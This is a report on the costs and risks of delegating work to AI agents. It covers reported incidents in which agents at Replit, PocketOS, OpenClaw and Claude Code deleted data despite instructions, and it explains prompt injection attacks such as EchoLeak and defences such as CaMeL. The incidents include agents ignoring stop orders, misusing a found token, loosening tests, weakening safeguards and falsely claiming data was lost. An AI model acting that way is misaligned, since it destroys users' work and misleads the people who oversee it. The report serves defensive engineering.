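Delegation saves time only while *q* is below one half. The developer saves 1.2 hours per task if one result in five is bad, but loses 0.4 hours if three in five are bad.

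The result depends heavily on the check. In the table, an error that the check misses takes 20 hours to put right later.

| Check | Average hours saved | Pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, catches every bad result | 2 − 4*q* | 50% |
| Two hours, catches every bad result | 1 − 4*q* | 25% |
| One hour, misses one bad result in five | 2 − 7.2*q* | 28% |
| No check | 3 − 20*q* | 15% |

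The 7.2 in the third row is the average number of hours lost to a bad result. A bad result loses four hours if the check catches it, which happens 80% of the time, and 20 hours if the check misses it. If the check takes three hours, delegation can never save time, however good the agent is.

Skipping the check is sometimes right. With an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the developer saves 2 hours per task without checking and 1.64 hours with the imperfect one-hour check. The check becomes worthwhile when the error rate *q* is above about 8%, or above 1.3% if a missed error takes 100 hours to repair. A company that lets some changes through without human review needs to know the error rate and the repair time for those changes.

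Missed errors take longer to repair when other work depends on them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it.

By this arithmetic, delegating a task with OpenAI's 25% success rate would lose an hour on average. That estimate is too pessimistic if people can rescue failed attempts. OpenAI counted any task that needed help as a failure, and a short hint may have been enough for some. If a rescue takes two hours instead of four, the average saving is 2 − 2*q*, which is positive for any agent that ever succeeds. This may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail more than half of their longer tasks. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they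 would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months, though the choice was hypothetical.

The calculation also assumes that one person does everything. In a company, the author of a change saves the three hours and a colleague spends the hour checking it. If the author redoes the bad results, the author's saving is 3 − 4*q*, so delegating looks worthwhile to the author until *q* reaches three quarters. When *q* is between one half and three quarters, the author saves time but the company loses it. A target for merged pull requests encourages delegation in this range because it measures authors' output but not reviewers' time.

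### Making results easier to check

Smaller changes are quicker to review and leave less to redo when something is wrong. GitHub's *The executive's guide* advises teams to keep changes small, because AI makes it easy to produce pull requests too large to review well. The company that He and colleagues studied was moving toward larger changes. After the target was set, its AI-written pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines, against 41 for the rest. An agent can easily divide its work, but each part should make sense by itself, or the reviewer will have to read all of them to understand one.

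Automated tests can do some of the checking, provided the agent can't alter them. An agent that can edit a failing test may loosen it until it passes, and the reviewer then sees a passing result that doesn't show the code works. The harness can give the agent read-only access to the tests, or run a clean copy of them after the agent finishes. If a test needs to change because the program is supposed to behave differently, a person should approve that edit separately. Agents can weaken other safeguards too. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents did this to safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

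Protected tests are still not enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automated scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, with the judgements of people who maintain such software. The maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, cautions that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults, such as ignoring a project's conventions. For now, a reviewer still has to check for problems the tests don't cover.

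Reviewers can check a change faster if the author attaches evidence that it works. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) argues that a pull request without such evidence only shifts work to later stages. For a bug fix, the evidence could be a test that failed before the change and passes after it, with the output of both runs. The harness should record that output itself, because agents sometimes report work as finished when it is not.

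He and his colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking which code nobody reads any more. A wording correction on a help page could reasonably need only an automated review. A change to how the program charges customers should have a human reviewer even if the agent is usually right, because a mistake could affect thousands of bills before anyone notices.

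## Agents that deleted databases and files

A reviewer can reject a bad pull request before it changes anything, and developers can usually revert one they have merged. When an agent deletes live data in the middle of a task, the user can't block the deletion or undo it unless someone arranged for that beforehand. Between July 2025 and November 2026, five users publicly described losing data this way. In four of the cases, the agent had been given written instructions that should have prevented the deletion. At least three of the users recovered their data from a copy the agent had not destroyed.

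### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is a service for building and running software in a web browser, largely by telling an agent what to make. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software, was using it to build an application around a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* (blogs.ua.es), he had worked with the agent for nine days, and the database was also stored in Replit. He told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes a program. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

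The agent then deleted the production database, which held the application's real data. According to Dhaka Stream, the lost data included records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be recovered. But Replit's introductory documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that returns a project and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. Vanlightly recounts that he then tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

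The false statement could have done lasting harm, because a rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint. The longer Lemkin spent rebuilding the database by hand, the more work he would have lost by rolling back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible". He pointed to Replit's one-click restore and acknowledged a problem with changes during a freeze. Other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, including the accusation that the agent invented reports and user data to cover up the loss. Replit later separated development databases from production ones and improved its rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

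Lemkin was relying on a code freeze, an instruction he had already seen fail. In a post about the day of the deletion, he wrote that he had started that morning excited to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes".

### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. A summary on bubbles.town gives the sequence that the founder, Jer Crane, reported:

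1. The agent found that a credential did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for a token, a string of characters that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a request to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

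The volume held the production database. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same request deleted both the database and its backups. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

Reports differ on what kind of token the agent found. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls it a "root API token", meaning one with unlimited powers, while the summary on bubbles.town describes a token created for adding and removing customers' web domains. These descriptions can both be right, because a token created for one task may allow many others. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* supports this, reporting that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed that kind of access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer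 gave the model access to production, which is true in effect, though on Crane's account it was unintentional.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, in what he called a confession. He matched them to Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules. "Both safeguards failed simultaneously," he wrote in a post quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*.

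The outage lasted 30 hours. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). A copy had evidently survived beyond the reach of the deletion request, although the customer could not restore it alone. Railway's role in the recovery supports Crane's account of the loss. The evidence for why the agent acted is weaker because, as The Verge warns, part of it is the chatbot's report about itself.

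### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", an instruction the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages.

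Yue's screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer to end the program by hand. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by then. It later acknowledged breaking the instruction and apologised.

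Yue blamed compaction, the shortening of a long record into a summary. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. This is plausible because compaction usually preserves recent messages but can drop early ones, as *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) explains. But CoClaw notes that nobody has independently confirmed her explanation.

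Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later orders to stop, which were the newest messages in the conversation. OpenClaw may have held them until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have read them and carried on. An order typed into the chat is an unreliable way to stop an agent in an emergency, because it works only if the model receives it and obeys. A stop button that ends the process doesn't depend on the model, but it can leave a task half done.

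VelvetShark reports that the agent had behaved well on Yue's test inbox for weeks, which falsely reassured her. The inbox was too small to fill the context window, so those weeks did not test whether the agent would retain her instruction after compaction. Before delegating a large job, it helps to try the agent on a copy of the data of similar size.

### Claude Code and the 614 folder links

In September 2026 a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analysed historical stock-option prices. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, then fix and test the copies. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) quotes the instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026).

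The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The new script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there, leaving the junctions themselves in place. A safe script would have removed each junction without touching its destination.

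According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted. The developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files. The script took 103 seconds, and the agent told him only after it had finished: "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

The deletion also reached the folder where Git, a program that records versions of files, kept the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted that he had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The account comes entirely from his Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and nobody has independently verified the loss. The discussion drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and the prevailing view was that he had neglected basic precautions.

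The criticism of the missing backup is fair, but the developer had thought about the risk. He had a copy for testing and an explicit rule, but neither helped because the copy was not really separate. According to gentic.news, Anthropic had released an opt-in sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. It does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows, so it may not have been available on his machine.

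### William Baude's lecture notes

On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had left a message admitting that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn term and his constitutional law notes from 2023. According to the Saudi newspaper Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), Claude had found one incorrect page reference, between pages 484 and 485, but had not corrected it.

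In the message, Claude described the files as impossible to restore, according to the translation in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026). But it also suggested trying Dropbox, the online storage service where Baude kept his files, and he recovered everything from its version history. The two statements are consistent if Claude meant only that it had no tool for restoring the files itself.

This is the least explained of the five cases. Cross notes that neither the model nor the way it accessed Baude's files is public, and lists a misread instruction, a fault in the file tools and overly broad permissions as possible causes. Deleting files was not part of updating page numbers, but the deletion could have been either scope expansion or a misdirected command. The account relies on Baude's post and the message he published with it.

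### What an agent's own explanation is worth

All five agents acknowledged the deletion, and some apologized at length. A language model composes such explanations afterwards, from the record of the task and patterns in its training data. "Panicked" is a common human excuse for a rash act, but it doesn't help an engineer identify which part of the system to change. Checkable facts are more useful evidence, such as whether a token had permission to delete volumes, or the script's log of 55,550 deletions.

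An agent's statements about recovery need the same caution, since it may not know about backups that its tools can't reach. The user should stop the agent, avoid writing anything more to the disk, and ask the storage provider before accepting that data is gone. Waiting can be harmful on a local drive. The CyberSec Guru describes another Claude Code deletion in which the drive physically erased the files within four minutes. Recovery programs could still list the files' names but found only zeros where the contents had been.

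### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction is text that the model reads along with everything else in its context window, and it makes some actions less likely. An enforced limit is a check in the harness, the operating system or an outside service that blocks an action regardless of what the model has read or concluded. In four of the incidents, an instruction was used where an enforced limit was possible.

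| Incident | Written instruction | A limit that would have enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Make no changes during the freeze | Read-only access to the database until the user ends the freeze |
| PocketOS | Cursor's safety rules and the project's own | A token that can change web domains but cannot delete storage |
| OpenClaw | Suggest deletions, but wait for approval | Permission to read mail but not to delete it |
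| Claude Code | Modify only the copy | Read-only access to the original files |

The instructions failed for different reasons. Yue's was probably lost from the record, and a better memory might have preserved it. *8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, a walkthrough of OpenClaw's code by codepointer, describes how the program lets the agent write important points to files before compaction and reloads those files in later sessions. That helps only if the agent recognises which points are important. It is more reliable for users to save the rule in such a file themselves, as Anthropic advises Claude's users to do, and it takes a minute.

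Better memory would probably not have helped PocketOS, whose agent could still list the rules it had broken, or the developer with the 614 junctions. His agent may have been trying to follow the instruction but been wrong about which files belonged to the copy. A rule like "don't touch the original" depends on the model knowing where the original is, but read-only access to those files doesn't.

Limits make an agent less convenient because they also block legitimate work. With read-only mail access, OpenClaw could have given Yue a list of messages, but she would have had to delete them herself or grant another permission after reading it. The developer would have had to copy each approved repair into the live project. Copying is little work compared with the repairs themselves, but it adds up if the agent needs to make live changes every few minutes.

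A limit must also cover every route to the action. A ban on the usual delete command may not stop a script that the agent writes, and such a script deleted the 48,218 files. Later harnesses can check commands automatically before running them, but the operating system's file permissions also apply to scripts. File permissions would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took place on Railway's computers. In that case, the limit had to be in the token or in Railway's own checks.

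### Credentials and production systems out of reach

Least privilege would have stopped the PocketOS deletion at its last step. If the token had allowed only changes to web domains, Railway would have refused the request. But someone has to create, store and eventually replace a separate token for each purpose, and the agent will halt more often because it lacks a permission its task requires. If a host issues only tokens with full permissions, the customer can still keep them out of any file the agent can read, but a person must then carry out the steps that need them.

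PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but the separation from production failed because the agent could read a production credential there. A test system therefore needs its own credentials and data, and production should refuse requests from it. At Replit, the agent working in development could change the production database directly, and the company's main fix was to separate development from production.

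Separate test and production systems take more work than a single system because someone has to keep the test version similar to the real one. Some faults will still appear only in production, where customers do things that the test data did not include. A single database may be enough for a hobby project with nothing to lose, but the extra upkeep is easy to justify for a company whose customers cannot rent out cars without the database.

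The same measures limit scope expansion. The PocketOS agent encountered a mismatched credential during a routine task, which was a good reason to stop and report. Instead, it deleted storage, which nobody had asked it to do. Telling an agent to stop at every obstacle would prevent much of this, but it would also make the agent less useful, since people delegate partly so that the agent will work around small problems. Limiting what the agent can access lets it keep trying different approaches without putting other systems at risk.

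Baude's agent needed to read the notes and write to one document, but it didn't need permission to delete anything. If he had given it a copy of that document in an otherwise empty folder, and no access to anything else, the syllabus would have been safe even if the cause was a faulty tool. He would then have had to move the finished document back, and a job involving several files would have taken longer to set up.

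### Previews that show the real target

Before deleting anything, a harness can show the user what a command will affect, but the preview must display the actual targets. In the case of the 614 junctions, a plain list would have shown thousands of paths that all appeared to lie inside the mirror. If the harness had followed each junction to its destination, then instead of a long list it could have reported that the command would delete 55,550 files, 48,218 of them outside the mirror.

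OpenAI's Codex has made a similar mistake. In a July 2026 statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described what the company found when it investigated reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files. The model tried to make $HOME, a name that normally stands for the user's personal folder, refer to a temporary folder instead. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake. A preview of the command would have had to print the folder's full location to expose the error, because "$HOME" would have looked harmless to anyone who thought the name had been changed. OpenAI found that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access and switched off the sandbox and the automatic review.

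A preview slows the agent down, because the harness must examine every file before the command runs and the user must be there to answer. Baude was at lunch, so his task would have waited. A harness can avoid most of this delay by letting the agent delete freely inside one folder and stopping to ask only when a target is outside it. The developer would then have seen only one question, about the mirror, which was the right thing to ask about.

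For mail, the preview is the list Yue asked for. Reading 200 subject lines takes a few minutes. This won't catch every error, because an important message can have a dull subject line, so the deletion should still be reversible.

### Delayed deletion and backups

Nobody can supervise a deletion that takes nine seconds. The developer who lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds was losing about 470 a second, so hundreds would have been gone by the time he had read one line of output. Delayed deletion gives people time to undo the mistake. The system hides the data at once but erases it only after, say, a week, and anyone with the right permission can restore it until then. Under LookOut's formula, an agent needed less confidence before acting if a wrong action was easy to undo, and the same reasoning applies to databases.

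Deleted data still takes up storage, and may still cost money, until it is permanently erased. A company that has promised to erase a customer's personal details will keep them for the length of that delay. An agent clearing a full disk frees no space by moving files into a recycle bin, so it may try to empty the bin. Permission to erase data permanently should therefore belong to a person, or at least to a different credential from the one used for ordinary deletion.

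Backups help when there is no delay, or when nobody notices the deletion until the delay has expired. They are useful only if the agent cannot reach them. PocketOS's backups were in the volume that the agent deleted, and the developer's Git history was in the project folder, but Baude's older versions were on Dropbox's servers. Synchronisation alone would not have been enough, because it copies deletions too, so he needed a service that kept earlier versions.

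A remote Git repository would probably have saved most of the developer's project if he had sent his changes to it regularly. But an agent that can send changes to a remote repository may also be able to overwrite its history, so the repository should be set to reject overwrites. The developer would then have to remove unwanted history himself, for example if someone accidentally stored a password there.

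If a company backs up its database every night, a deletion in the late afternoon still loses most of a day's work. More frequent backups reduce the loss but use more storage. Restoring data also takes time, during which customers may be unable to work. PocketOS got its data back but was down for 30 hours. Someone should practise a restoration before an agent gets access to the system, since an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete.

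### Why these stories give no failure rate

The September case, in which ten of eleven tasks went well, is poor evidence of how often agents fail. The developer posted because the eleventh task failed, and someone whose agent completed all eleven would have had no reason to write about it.

The same problem affects any count of incidents. To estimate how often agents delete something important by mistake, one would need

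failure rate = publicised incidents / (share of incidents that people publicise × number of tasks)

Nobody knows what share of serious deletions people publicise, or how many tasks agents have carried out in which they could have deleted something. If the share is one in a hundred and there were ten million such tasks, five publicised cases would mean 500 deletions, or one in 20,000 tasks. If the share is one in ten and there were a billion tasks, five cases would mean 50 deletions, or one in 20 million. Both sets of guesses are defensible, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of a thousand.

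Some cases also get more publicity than others. Yue's story spread partly because she worked in AI safety, and several of the others were more newsworthy because the agent wrote a quotable apology. A user who restores a folder in two minutes is unlikely to tell anyone. Incident databases have the same bias. An entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records the harm to the company and its customers, but a collection of such entries cannot include the uneventful tasks needed for comparison.

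The five cases also involved different models, harnesses and permissions, so even a correct average would be a poor guide to any one of them. A single case can still establish that a failure is possible, and a company that stores its backups in the same volume as its data should move them even if the failure rate is unknown.

The companies that make agents could come closer to measuring how often these failures happen. OpenAI counted "a handful of reports" for GPT-5.6, but again gave no number of tasks. With users' consent, a harness could record how many deletions it carries out and how many of them users later reverse. This would give a rate, though it would miss deletions nobody noticed and include some that users had requested and then regretted.

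## Assistants that follow instructions hidden in what they read

The five deletions were accidents, but outsiders can also cause failures deliberately. An assistant that reads email takes in text from anyone who knows its owner's address, and its language model may follow instructions in that text. This is called prompt injection. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, pass an employee's confidential data to a stranger. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

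### What Copilot could read and send out

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open, then adding what it finds to the model's prompt. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts, without repeating it themselves. The attacker needed no account at the company. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent the employee an email that read like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot.
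2. The employee later asked Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, the model put confidential details from its prompt into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the details to the attacker.

The employee did not have to click on anything. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of where the instructions had come from. Copilot could send information out just by showing a picture. A designer listing Copilot's powers might have missed this because it could not send email by itself.

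Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the wording of the email got past it. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing a link. The software loaded images only from approved sites, but the image request went through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

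Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and images from outside mail, and that companies can reportedly stop it from using outside messages in some situations. Stripping the links and images closes the route that EchoLeak took. Excluding outside messages goes further, but Copilot may then miss relevant information in them.

Other assistants have had similar flaws. In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the research service itself, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing.

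### One stream of text

The harness gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved emails as one sequence of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. He coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no dependable equivalent. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the model not to obey anything between them, but the markers and the warning are more text for the model to interpret.

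EchoLeak was therefore a design failure. The employee asked a reasonable question, and the model followed instructions in ordinary language, which is what models are useful for.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have an older name, "confused deputy", for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write there. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with its debugging output.

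Hardy could not blame any line of code. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could give it one for the billing file only if the customer already had that capability.

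Copilot was in the compiler's position because it acted on a stranger's request with an employee's permissions. The usual form of least privilege, limiting Copilot to the files its user may open, would not have stopped the leak, since the employee was allowed to read everything that leaked. Copilot's case is also harder to fix. The compiler received the file name separately, so engineers could attach the customer's authority to it, but the stranger's request to Copilot was part of an email, and nothing marked where it began.

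### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Under Willison's rule, an agent can leak data when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the task often makes one of the three unavoidable. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read it, so the developer must keep passwords out of the agent's reach or cut off its network access.

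An ordinary email assistant has all three, and removing any of them makes it less useful.

| What the designer removes | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant sees only a separate mailbox for public enquiries | Answers that draw on earlier correspondence, the calendar or files |
| Untrusted text | It reads only messages from colleagues | Help with mail from customers and anyone new |
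| A way out | It can write drafts but not send them, and its answers contain no images or links | Automatic replies, since the user must send each message |

For many people the last option is the least inconvenient, because sending a finished draft takes a few seconds. It works only if the designer finds every way data can leave the system, and EchoLeak used one that does not look like sending. The user must also read each draft before sending it, or they may send the attacker's message. Letting the assistant read only colleagues' mail is less secure than it sounds, because a colleague can forward a stranger's message.

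Researchers at Meta turned the idea into an "Agents Rule of Two", described on AgentWiki. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as sending information out.

Willison's rule covers only data theft, and an attacker may want something else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would miss the deadline even though no data had left the mailbox, so an assistant that can't send data out still needs limits on what it can change.

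### Training the model and filtering its input

Many users want an assistant with all three properties, so developers also try to make attacks fail, for example by training models to resist them. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trains its models against it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

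OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks it was tested on. OpenAI also used a harder outside test, with 1,810 attacks selected from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect attacks.

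The other approach is to change the text before the model acts on it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. A separate model can delete suspicious instructions, or the harness can mark outside text or repeat the user's request after it. A company can add these defenses to a model it did not train. But legitimate email often contains instructions, such as "please send me the report by Friday". Removing them all would make the email useless, so a filter has to estimate which ones are hostile. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier because it resembled an ordinary request.

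Training handles this better in principle, because the model has the user's request and can treat the line about the report as information. It also needs no extra component, but only someone able to train the model can do it, and the results depend heavily on the situation. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol read a message board containing instructions to do things such as disclose private information, and followed them in 52% of runs, while Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use, but an attacker can also revise a message repeatedly.

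### Why a low success rate may be too high

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *n* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 44% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 3% | 19% | 88% |

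To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 100,000. A filter that caught 95% of the attacks that Astra misses would lower the rate to about one in 9,500, and the chance over 1,000 attempts to 10%. This assumes that the filter and the model make unrelated mistakes, but a well-disguised message is likely to get past both.

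Real attempts are not independent. A model that has resisted a message once will probably resist it again, so the table overstates the risk from an attacker who only repeats the same message. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the table suggests. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

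Those conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The models are also older than Astra. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, and a real attacker would often lack the information these attackers had. But a real attacker can send one email to many companies. At a success rate of 0.21%, a message sent once to each of 1,000 assistants would succeed about twice on average.

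Detection rates that would be impressive elsewhere are poor in security, and Willison calls a 95% detection rate "very much a failing grade". A spam filter that misses one message in twenty is still useful because each missed message does little harm, but one successful injection may expose a whole mailbox.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is meant to limit what an attack can do even if the attack fools a model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

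Debenedetti and colleagues use the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no notes. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it.
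2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It finds the notes and stores them where the planning model cannot see them.
3. The reading model goes through the notes and returns a document name and an email address. It can't return a new step for the plan.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries their label.
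5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow the document to go only to people who may already read it, and require the user's approval for anyone else.

Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the notes to send the attacker every document in the user's storage. The instruction may mislead the model that reads the notes, but the program has no step that sends every document, and nothing in the notes can add one.

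A better attack replaces Bob's address with the attacker's own. The program still runs as planned, and with only the two models it would send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's proposal and added the labels to correct it. With the labels, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user, because the attacker is not among the document's permitted readers.

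The attacker could also replace the document's name with the name of another file that Bob is allowed to read. The labels would permit this, and Bob would receive the wrong file. CaMeL restricts where data can go, but it can't guarantee that the reading model extracted the right data, so training a model to resist injection is still useful inside CaMeL.

The system may also have to ask the user about the honest request. Bob probably asked for the document because he did not have it, so he may not be on its list of readers. The labels alone do not distinguish his request from the one with the attacker's address, and only the user can tell which it is.

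### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software, with 35 goals for an attacker. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against CaMeL in 629 combinations of a task and an attack. But without any attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a less strict system that lets the model see each result before choosing its next step. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison with an adapted version of CaMeL, so the difference might be smaller in another test.

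CaMeL fails some tasks partly because its planning model has to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can find the address in a search result by reading it, but CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

CaMeL's protection reduced task success less for stronger models. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

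To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when each agent used it. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from zero against GPT-5.5 to 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. The researchers caution that the zero may only mean the benchmark's attacks are too weak for newer models.

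The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent sent a request to another. The first agent handled a stranger's text safely but then pasted it into its request, and the second agent's planning model treated the text as an instruction from its user. In one demonstration, the second agent sent job applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the intended colleague. Passing outside text separately from the request stopped every attack in the test.

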